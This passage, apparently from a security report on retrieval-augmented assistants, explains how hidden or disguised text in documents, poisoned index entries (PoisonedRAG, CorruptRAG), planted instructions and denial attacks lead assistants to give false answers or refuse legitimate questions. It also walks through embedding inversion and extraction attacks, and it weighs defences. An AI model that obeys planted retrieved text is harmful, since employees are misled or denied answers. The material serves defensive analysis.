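Web pages have the font problem too. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues used malicious fonts to put instructions into pages that looked harmless to readers.

Office files have more places to hide text, including comments, hidden rows and sheets, speaker notes, document properties, and picture descriptions. They can also display a value differently from how they store it. In Li's main example, a budget cell stores 1,000,000 with a format that shows figures in thousands, so Excel displays $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers in the study returned the larger number. A person could approve a budget of $1,000 while the assistant reports a million, even though nobody has hidden any text.

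Parsers also drop visible text. Li built an equipment manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Several common parsers read only the body of a Word document, so the model never receives the limit. An employee who asks about a pump's safety could get an answer that omits the most important fact, even though every sentence in it is correct.

Unusual Unicode characters can disguise text from software while leaving it easy for a person to read. pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code published with a study of RAG data loaders, lists invisible zero-width characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, added accents, and marks that reverse text direction. If a supplier spells "penalty" with a Cyrillic "а", an employee sees the usual word, but an exact search for "penalty" won't find it.

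Scans and photographs need character recognition, which picks up whatever words the picture contains, including a note at the edge that nobody noticed. Resizing can also create words. Applications often shrink large images before processing them, typically by calculating each new pixel from a small group of old ones. An attacker who knows the method can choose those old pixels so that letters appear only in the smaller image. The employee then sees an ordinary photograph at full size, while the software reads text. Showing the employee the smaller image would reveal the text. The application could also refuse images that need shrinking, but then it would have to reject detailed engineering drawings.

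### What happened in tests

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested data loaders, the components that open documents and pass their text to a RAG system. They automated 19 techniques for injecting hidden text or disguising visible text in Word, HTML and PDF files and tried them on five popular loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The team also reports high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service.

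The 74.4% figure is for a set of test scenarios and depends on the techniques, formats and loaders the researchers chose. It isn't the chance that a hostile quotation would work against one company's parser. To find that out, the company would have to run similar files through its own software.

In later tests, the result varied with the software. Liu and Ming ran their 25 PDF constructions through 16 parsers and document-processing systems, and each construction worked on at least one. The text a program extracted differed from what it displayed in 9 cases for Adobe Acrobat and 22 for Pdfium, Chrome's PDF engine. They then sent documents to seven commercial LLM services through the vendors' APIs. Between 12 and 21 of the constructions misled each service at least once in ten attempts.

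One success in ten attempts is a generous criterion, but a stricter one would change the results little. When the services summarised a document, 69 pairings of a construction and a service succeeded at least once, and 65 of those succeeded in at least eight of the ten attempts. When the services answered a question about the document, 96 of the 100 pairings that succeeded at least once did so in at least eight attempts. Liu and Ming also removed the constructions from the same documents and repeated the test 1,260 times, and none of these runs produced the kind of false answer they were looking for. The planted text contained false claims and altered answers but no instructions, so the attacks only required the models to rely on the text they received.

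For Office files, Li examined ten parsers and found 31 places where the output of at least one differs from what a person sees. In 19 the parser extracts hidden content, and in 12 it omits visible content. Li then built five attack scenarios and tried each ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, in the versions offered in October 2026. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The number format scenario succeeded most often, at 88%. Each scenario used only a few documents, so these percentages are better evidence that current products are vulnerable than of how vulnerable each one is.

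Both studies found that the route from file to model mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 of the PDF constructions through OpenAI's interface and to 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Li's trials, Claude's chat assistant gave misleading answers 80% of the time. Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, did so only 24% of the time, because it often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. When Li gave the output of a single parser directly to three current models, all three answered wrongly in every trial.

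A company that changes its parser or cloud provider needs to repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same model. The company may not know which parser a provider uses, but test files can help identify it. Liu and Ming made a four-page PDF from which each of their 16 systems extracted a different combination of text. A malicious employee could use the same method to identify the parser, but an outside supplier could not.

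### Comparing the page with the text

The most direct defence is to compare the text visible on the page with the text extracted from the file. The application renders each page as an image, recognises the text in it, and holds the file for review if the two texts differ too much. This can expose hidden or substituted words and changes of order. It can't expose a hostile sentence that is plainly visible on the page, and whether the software detects very faint or tiny print depends on the quality of the recognition.

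An application could also discard the extracted text and use only the image. Li estimates that having a model read page images costs about a hundred times as much as extracting text. Recognition can also lose legitimate content, for example by confusing an O with a 0 in a part number or dropping the structure of a large table.

Developers may make exceptions to reading page images because of the expense. In Google's Gemini web chat, none of Liu and Ming's 25 constructions worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that the service was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, and the service did not notify the user that its method had changed. Liu and Ming suspect that it changed because of cost. An attacker could exploit such a page limit by adding blank pages, so an application that relies on page images should hold or reject a document that is too long to render.

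Li's defence, Prism, avoids most rendering by working out from the Office file itself which text is visible and how each number should appear. This takes about half a millisecond. In all 28 additional test documents, it recovered the text as a human reader would see it. Text box positions are harder to calculate, so Prism renders documents that contain them with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Almost every presentation and 21% of Word documents in Li's sample contain text boxes, so the fast method covers spreadsheets much better than slides.

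Most hidden text is harmless. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents, comments in 5% of the spreadsheets, and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. A filter that deletes everything a reader doesn't normally see would delete all of this, including notes that an employee may want to ask about. Searchable scans are even harder to handle, because many scanners put an invisible layer of recognised text over the picture of the page, and deleting that layer may leave no extractable text. It is usually better to keep hidden text in a separate field, marked as hidden, and leave it out of the index until someone has compared it with the page.

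Checking only the extracted text takes less computation, but it discards evidence of where and how the words appeared on the page. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a classifier for hostile prompts, missed many of these instructions when it received only the extracted text. Detectors that used only the file's structure also did poorly once the harmless files contained similar modifications. A detector that used both text and structure correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set.

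That still means about 80 mistakes in 1,946 files. The researchers generated every file themselves, and they don't claim that the result applies to real documents or to unfamiliar hiding methods. But their work supports running the check while the file's structure is still available.

A structural scanner can run quickly at that point. Liu and Ming's takes less than 0.3 seconds per PDF. It flagged all 25 of their constructions, but they designed its rules around those constructions. On ordinary files, it found signs of hidden text in fewer than 0.5% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, but it flagged the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. An application that rejected every flagged file would lose about one in fifteen papers over fonts alone, so flags are better used to select files for rendering.

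### Cleaning characters and recording origin

Normalising characters means replacing unusual forms with standard ones and removing invisible characters. This helps searches and filters recognise disguised words, but it can damage legitimate text. One common form of Unicode normalisation turns 10³ into 103, which would be a serious error in a pump's specifications. Removing invisible characters can also damage Persian text, which uses a zero-width character in spelling, and text that mixes Arabic with part numbers, which may need direction marks. Standard normalisation does not replace Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and replacing them everywhere would garble a Russian supplier's address.

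Narrower rules lose less of the original text. The application can remove zero-width characters only from scripts that don't use them, and flag words that mix alphabets without changing them. It should keep the original so that an employee can check a figure. These measures don't affect hidden sentences written in ordinary letters. For example, the list of things the scanner in pajola's toolkit can detect includes four kinds of character trick, but not transparent or zero-size text.

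Recording where text came from makes mistakes easier to trace and reverse, though it doesn't remove text or detect attacks. The purchasing portal already stores the account, file name and upload time. It could add the parser's name and version, along with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the original file. For each passage, it could record the page and whether the text came from the body, a comment, a hidden layer or character recognition. The index has to keep these details with each chunk. The company can then find and reprocess every file handled by a parser version that turns out to have another fault like Tika's, or remove all the chunks from a supplier that proves dishonest.

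The record takes up storage space and may contain personal data, such as an author's name from the document's properties. It also identifies the uploader more reliably than the author, for example when a buyer attaches a PDF that a supplier emailed. The upload form could ask where the document came from, though some buyers will leave the field blank.

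## Who can read the text once it is indexed

When the indexer writes a parsed quotation into the index, it creates a second copy of a confidential document. The file store checks an access list each time someone opens the original, but that check doesn't run when the assistant retrieves a chunk from the index. According to OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, such a copy needs additional protection because the document archive's regular safeguards don't cover it.

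One record for the pump quotation might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What someone who reads it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chunk | "Model P-40, €1,180 each for 40 or more" | The price |
| Embedding | A list of 1,536 numbers | The subject, and possibly some of the words |
| Metadata | Supplier, file name, page 3, upload date | Who made an offer, and when |
| Permissions | Pump buyers, purchasing managers | Who may read the original |

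The permissions are the easiest field to lose, because the indexer typically runs under an account that can open every file, and it copies only the text unless a developer has written code to copy the access rules. Many documents inherit their permissions from a folder, so the indexer has to work out who can open each file and store that list with every chunk. Without that field, an employee who can't open the quotation can still ask the assistant for its prices (LLM02 at the retriever).

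### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the assistant fetches ten chunks per question, and a valve buyer asks about pump prices. The buyer is allowed to read only four of the ten highest-scoring chunks in the whole index. If the application searches first and filters afterwards, it discards six chunks and the model answers from the other four. The best permitted chunk on delivery times might have ranked eleventh, and then the model never receives it. When the application filters first, the search ranks only permitted chunks and returns ten of them, if there are that many.

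Filtering afterwards can also reveal that the other six exist. If the page lists four sources where it usually lists ten, the buyer can guess that the application withheld something relevant. By asking about each supplier in turn and counting the sources, the buyer might learn which ones have submitted confidential offers.

Fetching extra chunks before filtering helps only sometimes. If the permitted chunks are spread evenly through the ranking, fetching 25 results leaves about ten for an employee who is allowed to read 40% of the index. For an employee who is allowed to read 1%, the application would need to fetch about 1,000 to leave ten. When a question is about a confidential project, the top results may all be forbidden. Filtering first avoids these problems, but a strict filter can slow down the approximate search methods that large indexes use, or make them miss good matches.

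Where the filter runs also matters. In a simulation in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), filtering in application code after retrieval leaked text between customers in 2 of 1,000 queries, while row-level filtering inside a PostgreSQL database leaked nothing. With so few leaks, all caused by simulated software bugs, the result doesn't show how often real applications leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey that cites the same figures, concludes that checks in the database engine eliminate this kind of leakage. A better reason to prefer these checks is that they apply even when a developer forgets about permissions while writing a query. They still need correct permissions data, and an application that connects as the database administrator may bypass them.

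A provider that runs the assistant for several manufacturers can give each its own index. A missing filter then can't mix one customer's quotations with another's, although the application could still open the wrong index. Within a single company, separate indexes soon become impractical because ten overlapping groups of employees produce up to 1,024 combinations of permissions, and a document that several groups share would need a copy in each group's index. It therefore makes sense to give each customer a separate index and use permission filters within it.

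*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends a second check before retrieved text reaches the model, because permission rules have little control over what the model does with the text afterwards. The review also describes newer filters that screen text based on the purpose of the question and the sensitivity of each passage. Such a filter might remove a salary from an otherwise unrestricted document. Because the filter can make mistakes, it should only remove text from what the ordinary permissions allow.

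### Old permissions and missed copies

Permissions in the index are copies as well, and they go out of date. Suppose a buyer moves to another department on Monday morning and the application refreshes its permissions every night. If the index lists individual names, the buyer can still retrieve pump prices for the rest of the day. If it lists groups and the application looks up the buyer's current groups for each question, the buyer loses access as soon as someone updates the group. In both cases, a change to the quotation's own access list doesn't take effect until the nightly refresh. Checking the retrieved chunks against the file store before every answer would apply the change immediately, but responses would be slower.

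*Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between a metadata update and the matching vector update when two separate systems hold them. A single database can eliminate this gap by updating both together. The refresh schedule matters far more for the purchasing company, though, because a nightly refresh can leave permissions out of date for up to 24 hours.

Deletion is harder because there are more copies. If a supplier withdraws its quotation, an administrator may delete the PDF and its chunks in the live index but leave the text in backups, cached answers, the conversation log and a developer's test index. *SMA* (2025), a study of how RAG systems reveal their documents, describes removal from a vector database as relatively easy but often overlooked, and calls for deletion logs that others can verify. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues,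 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone.

The file hash stored with each chunk helps find copies of an upload. It won't find an earlier version of the same quotation, because any change to a file changes its hash. The index therefore also needs the quotation number. After a deletion, an administrator can search every store for a distinctive sentence from the document. Backups are hard to edit, but the company can keep a list of deletions and reapply it after restoring one.

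### Reconstructing text from an embedding

Some companies send only embeddings to a hosted database and keep the text on their own servers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this can still expose the text. Their method, Vec2Text, performs embedding inversion, which means reconstructing a text from its embedding. (An intruder who steals complete records doesn't need it, because the records include the chunks.)

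The attacker has a stolen embedding e and can submit texts to φ, the embedding model that produced it. The goal is to find the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the attacker trains two language models to guess:

1. The attacker collects millions of public texts and obtains their embeddings. For five million passages of 70 tokens, this cost about $35 at 2023 prices.
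2. The first model, the inverter, learns from these pairs to produce a text from an embedding.
3. The attacker computes embeddings of the inverter's guesses. The second model, the corrector, learns to improve a guess from the guess itself, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings.
4. To attack a stolen embedding, the attacker takes the inverter's first guess and applies the corrector repeatedly, computing a new embedding after each round and keeping the closest candidates.

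The inverter alone recovered almost no Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 41% of the passages, and to 92% when the attack kept several candidates in each round. Vec2Text also recovered 89% of the full names in clinical notes of the same length, which contained invented patient names.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the Wikipedia test with the published models and recovered 94%. They also found that the attack depends heavily on text length and works best near the length used in training. The attack could even recover some strings with little meaning, reconstructing 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings. Part numbers in a quotation may be similarly exposed.

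*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained Vec2Text on newer commercial embedding models but allowed only five rounds of correction and a single candidate, so its lower recovery rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

| Study | Embedding model | Text | Exact recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% |
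| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI, 2023 | About 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI, 2023 | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI, newer | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI, newer | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

The health-related instructions often follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well a model could guess them without the embedding. They also did not measure the recovery of numbers, which would matter most in a price table.

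These texts are much shorter than a typical chunk of a few hundred words. On collections averaging more than 125 tokens, Morris and colleagues rarely came close to recovering the full wording, but they still scored between 52 and 65 out of 100 for overlap of individual words. A stolen embedding of a price table might therefore reveal the supplier and the product but get the price wrong. This supports OWASP's advice that companies treat the source text as exposed when embeddings leak, even if the documents themselves remain encrypted, and consider this when deciding whether data protection law requires them to report the breach.

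### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2Text needs a new inverter and corrector for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes this requirement with an attack called ZSInvert. A general-purpose LLM proposes wordings, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. ZSInvert recovers key parts of the meaning, but the attacker still has to submit the proposals to the original embedding model.

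TEIA, an attack from 2024, works without access to the embedding model. The attacker trains a substitute on a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings. On one dataset with OpenAI embeddings, TEIA scored 0.22 out of 1 for matching word sequences, against 0.14 for an older attack, so most of the wording was wrong. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the requirements of six inversion methods and finds that each needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A malicious employee could get such pairs by adding notes to the purchasing index and later stealing a backup, since the employee knows the text of the notes.

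Hiding the name of the embedding model offers little protection. The length of a stolen vector narrows down which model produced it. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model without seeing any vectors, by sending odd queries, such as random letters, to a search system. They compared the documents it returned with those each candidate model would retrieve, and ruled out the candidates whose results differed. The method assumes the attacker has the same documents, which is realistic for a public collection but not for confidential quotations.

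### Learning about the index from its answers

A person with an ordinary account can also attack the index through the assistant's answers. One such attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular document is in the index. Suppose a buyer has seen a supplier's draft offer and wants to know whether the supplier submitted it to a confidential tender. The buyer can blank out ten words of the draft and ask the assistant to fill them in. If the assistant gets nine right, the document may be in the index, but the model may also have predicted the words from general knowledge.

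Tran and colleagues describe a refinement that compares the result with that of a similar assistant without the document. If that assistant also supplies eight of the ten words, the test provides little evidence. If it supplies only two, the evidence is much stronger. Xu and colleagues' survey includes other attacks, in which the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. Tran and colleagues add that such tests become considerably stronger when the application reveals the probabilities the model assigned to its words, so the application shouldn't return them to users.

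In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to recover the stored text itself. One part of the attacker's question resembles the wanted text, so that retrieval selects it, and the other part asks the model to repeat what it received. An attacker who doesn't know what the index contains can use random web text for the first part. In more recent attacks, the attacker builds each new question from the chunks that earlier answers revealed, gradually recovering more of the collection.

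*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines verbatim leakage as a response y that contains a sensitive passage s from the index, written s ⊆ y. This is easy to check automatically, but the definition doesn't cover a paraphrase that reveals the same information, such as a confidential price. A system prompt that only forbids copying doesn't rule out paraphrases either, and the confidential text is still in the context if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

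Permission filters are more dependable here because the model can't repeat a chunk it never received. In the tender example, a filter before the search would also defeat the membership test. But filters don't help when users are allowed to search a document but not to have a full copy. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of a licensed collection whose subscribers may retrieve passages, but whose operator must prevent the model from reproducing whole chapters.

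### What noise, encryption and query limits achieve

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in RAG systems, found relatively few proposals for protecting embeddings themselves. One of the simplest is to add small random numbers to each embedding. The search should still find similar texts, but the attacker loses the fine detail needed for inversion. Another is 8-bit quantisation, which rounds each number in the embedding to one of 256 values.

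In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested noise as a defense against an attacker who expects it. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Protection | Attack | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | Ordinary Vec2Text (Morris and colleagues) | Falls to 13% of the original score | About 2% lower |
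| The same noise | Vec2Text retrained on noisy embeddings (Wang and colleagues) | Falls from 63 to 19 | As above |
| The same noise | Vec2Text with noise removal (Wang and colleagues) | Falls from 63 to 49 | As above |
| 8-bit quantisation | Ordinary Vec2Text (Seputis and colleagues) | Falls from 59 to 19 on one collection, 36 to 27 on another | Almost unchanged |

Retraining alone helps little because the corrector subtracts one noisy embedding from another, which doubles the variance of the noise. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to remove noise from both embeddings first, using only noisy examples and the known statistical properties of the noise. The attack still scored 40 when the standard deviation of the noise was doubled, and Morris and colleagues found that noise above 0.01 seriously damages search. On news articles averaging 61 tokens, the new attack scored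 only 8, but ordinary Vec2Text scored 10 without any noise, so most of the protection came from the length of the text. The quantisation results may similarly overstate the protection, because Seputis and colleagues used existing attack models and didn't retrain them on rounded embeddings.

Encrypting disks and backups keeps a thief who has the files but not the key from reading them, and it doesn't affect search results. But the database has to decrypt the records to search them, so this encryption doesn't protect against an intruder in the running system or a user who asks questions. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report significant difficulties in using it at scale.

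*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines a less resource-intensive approach, in which software transforms the embeddings differently for each access policy. One version applies a secret rotation R to every vector under a policy. Because (Rq)·(Rc) = q·c, searches within that policy return exactly the same results as they would without the rotation. The rotation also preserves the distances between stored vectors, so a thief can still see which chunks resemble each other. A thief who also knows the embedding model and the text of enough chunks can calculate R with ordinary algebra. For embeddings of 768 numbers, 768 independent examples are enough. The thief can then undo the rotation and run a normal inversion attack.

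Query limits mainly slow down extraction and don't affect search quality. Suppose an index holds 10,000 chunks and each answer reveals five. Copying everything takes at least 2,000 questions. If each question retrieves chunks at random, some will repeat, and reaching 90% of the index takes about 4,600 questions, or 46 days at a limit of 100 a day. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and an attacker who chooses questions well or uses several accounts would finish sooner. A limit also does almost nothing to protect a single price, because one question may reveal it.

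## How planted text gets selected by retrieval

An outside supplier can't ask the purchasing assistant questions, but every quotation it uploads adds text to the index. A malicious employee can do the same with a note. This text can affect an answer only if the retriever selects it, and the retriever selects only a handful of chunks for each question.

### The rule that picks the chunks

The retriever scores each chunk by cosine similarity, q·c / (‖q‖‖c‖), where q and c are the embeddings of the question and the chunk, and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Some systems use the dot product q·c alone, which also grows with the length of the vectors.

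Suppose k is 3, and the best genuine chunks for a question about pump deliveries score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76. An attacker plants a chunk that scores 0.85. The retriever now returns the chunks scoring 0.85, 0.82 and 0.79, and the model never receives the one scoring 0.76. If only that chunk gave the right delivery time, the answer will be wrong or incomplete even if the model ignores the planted text.

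The planted chunk needed only a score above 0.76 to be selected, not the top score. It also competes only with the few chunks closest to the question, so a large index offers little protection by itself.

Some applications add a reranking step. The retriever might fetch 20 chunks, and a second model compares each one with the question more carefully and keeps the best three. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes this as a way to balance speed and accuracy. A planted chunk has to be selected at both stages.

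### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacker's task into two conditions. The planted text must rank among the top k results for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The researchers checked the generation condition by giving a model the planted text as its only context.

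Each planted text in their attack has one part for each condition. If the attacker doesn't know the embedding model, the first part repeats the target question, because no other text is as similar to it. The researchers had a language model write the second part, a false passage of about 30 words.

They also tested each part of the planted text alone on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Texts that only repeated the question took all five places in the context, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. False passages without the question took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Together, the two parts took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

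On HotpotQA, another collection, the false passages succeeded every time without the repeated question. A false passage that stays on topic may therefore rank highly without repeating the question. This matters for the purchasing assistant because a pump quotation already resembles questions about pumps.

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted texts per question and k = 5.

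| Collection | Genuine texts in the index | Correct answers without an attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 92% |

In a further test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions, which supports the point about index size. The models are old now, so these figures are best read as a historical baseline. They are also slightly high, because the researchers counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a success. In one such response, GPT-4 placed the false claim "in an alternate universe". When the researchers read the responses themselves, GPT-4's figure for Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

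Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attack didn't target. Planted texts reached the context for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that checks its assistant with a random sample of questions would therefore probably miss the attack.

### How many planted texts it takes

Using five planted texts with k = 5 favors the attacker, who can then fill the whole context. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the attack succeeded for 44% to 54% of the questions, depending on the collection. When three were planted, it succeeded for 78% to 84%.

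Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed an attack called CorruptRAG for an attacker who can add only one text per question. The text mentions the correct answer, describes it as out of date, and asserts the false one. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG succeeded for 85% to 97% of the questions with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded for 52% to 69% under the same conditions. CorruptRAG also worked with three retrievers (89% to 97%), and raising k from 5 to 30 made little difference.

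One text can outweigh 29 others partly because few of the others answer the question. The researchers looked at the five texts retrieved for each of 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three were relevant.

The attacker has to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system before the attack, which a malicious employee could do. An outside supplier couldn't, but it wouldn't need to ask about its own delivery times. *ToxicRAG* (2026) proposes another attack, which presents a false claim as an update and doesn't involve querying the target system or knowing its embedding model.

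The most effective wording for planted text varies by model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors. The paper's own attack, a passage of at most 100 words that states the correct answer and explicitly denies it, did best on Mistral-7B, a small open model, but other attacks did better on some of the remaining models. A company that tests its assistant with only one kind of planted text could underestimate its exposure.

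Later work also suggests that planted texts seldom need to support one another. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that at least one planted passage would have been enough alone in 91 of 92 cases where a model gave the attacker's answer under PoisonedRAG. (This is consistent with a single text succeeding about half the time, because here only the most persuasive of several passages had to work.) When the study spread the evidence for a false answer over several passages, Llama-3-8B gave that answer for only 27 of 311 questions, and four of those weren't new.

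Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. GPT-4o, a much older model, was within one scenario of GPT-5.3. Safety violation rates varied much more among the OpenAI models, from 33% to 87%, which the paper presents as a sign of better safety training in newer models. But 15 scenarios are too few to rank models. This attack used two documents, and one of them alone never produced malicious output. A reviewer who checks uploads one at a time could miss such a pair.

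These results may understate the risk for facts found only in a company's own documents, because the benchmark questions are mostly about public facts. Zhurekbay and colleagues note that stronger models may resist planted text better because they compare it with what they learned in training. That comparison can help with a question about who wrote a song, but not with one about the delivery time of a particular pump, which appears only in the quotation.

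### A false answer, an instruction, or no answer

Planted text can serve three different aims, and all of them depend on the retrieval condition.

To get a false answer, an attacker needs only a false statement that the model will repeat. Suppose a supplier needs 14 weeks to deliver a pump but writes four in its quotation. The assistant reports four weeks and cites the quotation. This is misinformation (LLM07), even though the model summarised its source correctly. An employee who opens the cited page will find the same figure and may trust the answer more. Checking helps only if the employee uses a source the supplier didn't write, such as the record of its past deliveries.

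False statements can also multiply. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that adds biased documents to the index, then adds further documents based on the biased answers. Employees could do something similar by accident. If a buyer saves the assistant's answer as a note, the index contains two documents with the four-week figure, and the second appears to come from a colleague.

An attacker can instead use retrieval to deliver an instruction to the model. One instruction can affect the answers to many questions, whereas a false delivery time mostly affects answers about that delivery. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this with a single planted document meant to make a model answer "Yes" to every question. Among questions that hadn't produced a "Yes" before the attack, the success rate was often close to 100% across 11 models and 11 datasets. Models trained to follow instructions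 were generally more vulnerable.

The remaining aim is to prevent an answer. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, in which planted text makes a RAG system refuse legitimate questions. A supplier might want this if a buyer is about to ask for a competitor's price.

Planted texts could also cause refusals without being persuasive, by crowding other texts out of the context. Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question, and these filled the context. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the context lacked the answer. The researchers didn't count refusals, but the context gave the model nothing to answer from. Crowding takes k planted texts for each question, while a single text that provokes a refusal might be enough.

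Employees may not recognise denial as an attack, because the assistant should also say "I can't find that" when a quotation really is missing. The application could log which chunks were in the context for each question. If one supplier's chunk keeps appearing in unanswered questions about other suppliers, somebody should read it. On the threat map, "LLM09 at the retriever" describes this attack better than LLM06 (Unbounded Consumption), because nobody has overloaded the system.

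### Why a filter for commands misses a false statement

Many applications screen retrieved text for injected commands by checking for wording that is addressed to the model or meant to control its response. "Delivery within four weeks" contains no such wording, and it reads the same whether it is true or false. To detect a false claim, the filter would need data on the supplier's actual delivery times.

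Zhang and colleagues tested a detector based on a language model. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained a direct command, and the success rate of that attack fell to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which contain no command, and one version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% of the time. A protective instruction in the prompt reduced the success rate of the direct commands from 78% to 63% but left that version of CorruptRAG at 94%.

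In the CorruptRAG test, the detector also flagged 20% of the harmless texts (a true-negative rate of 80%), so it was more likely to flag a harmless text than a planted one. If these errors were independent, all five genuine chunks for a question would pass the filter only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A command filter is still useful against planted instructions. But if a team marks poisoning as "handled" on its map because it has one, it has covered only one of the attacker's aims.

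### What the defences gain and what they cost

Zou et al. and Zhang et al. tested several defences on Natural Questions. The studies used different models, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Defence | Attack | Planted texts per question | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the question before searching | PoisonedRAG | 5 | 97% | 87% |
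| Reword the question before searching | CorruptRAG | 1 | 97% | 91% |
| Delete identical texts | PoisonedRAG | 5 | 97% | 97% |
| Assess the relevance of retrieved texts | PoisonedRAG | 5 | 97% | 78% |
| Correct knowledge expansion | PoisonedRAG | 1 | 69% | 14% |
| Correct knowledge expansion | CorruptRAG | 1 | 97% | 80% |

Rewording the user's question helps a little because the planted text matches the original wording more closely than the new one. This defense doesn't require an assumption about the number of planted chunks, but it does rely on the attacker having targeted one particular wording.

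**More text.** Knowledge expansion means retrieving more texts, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. It assumes that the attacker can add only a few. Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 on HotpotQA, which left planted texts with only about a tenth of the context, and the attack still succeeded for 41% of the questions. The longer context also makes every answer more expensive. The stronger version in the table, from Zhang and colleagues, worked much better against PoisonedRAG than against CorruptRAG. (Their table gives 14% for PoisonedRAG, while their text gives 1%.)

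**Source weighting** multiplies each chunk's score by a weight that can reflect how trusted its source is. In the example with k = 3, if established suppliers have a weight of 1 and the attacker is a new supplier with a weight of 0.9, the planted chunk's score falls from 0.85 to 0.765, which is still above the 0.76 it has to beat. With a weight of 0.8, its score falls to 0.68 and it isn't retrieved. But an honest new supplier's chunk would then need an original score above 0.95 to be retrieved, so the company might miss a better offer.

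Weighting can withstand any number of planted chunks if they all come from low-weight sources, but it fails if the attacker gets into a trusted source. For instance, text planted by an intruder at the data vendor would get the vendor's high weight. The benefit therefore depends on how well the low weights match the sources that real attackers use, and the purchasing company would learn little about that from a test on Wikipedia questions.

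Deleting identical texts had no effect because the language model had worded each planted text differently. A looser test could catch paraphrases, but it might also delete a supplier's revised quotation, which often differs from the old one by a single price. Both tests assume at least two planted texts, but CorruptRAG needs only one.

The application can also limit how many chunks from one supplier enter the context. If the limit is one chunk in five, an attacker with a single account could no longer fill the context, and PoisonedRAG's success rate should drop towards the 44% to 54% that Zou and colleagues measured for one planted text. However, if an honest supplier's prices and delivery terms are in separate chunks, the model would receive only one of them.

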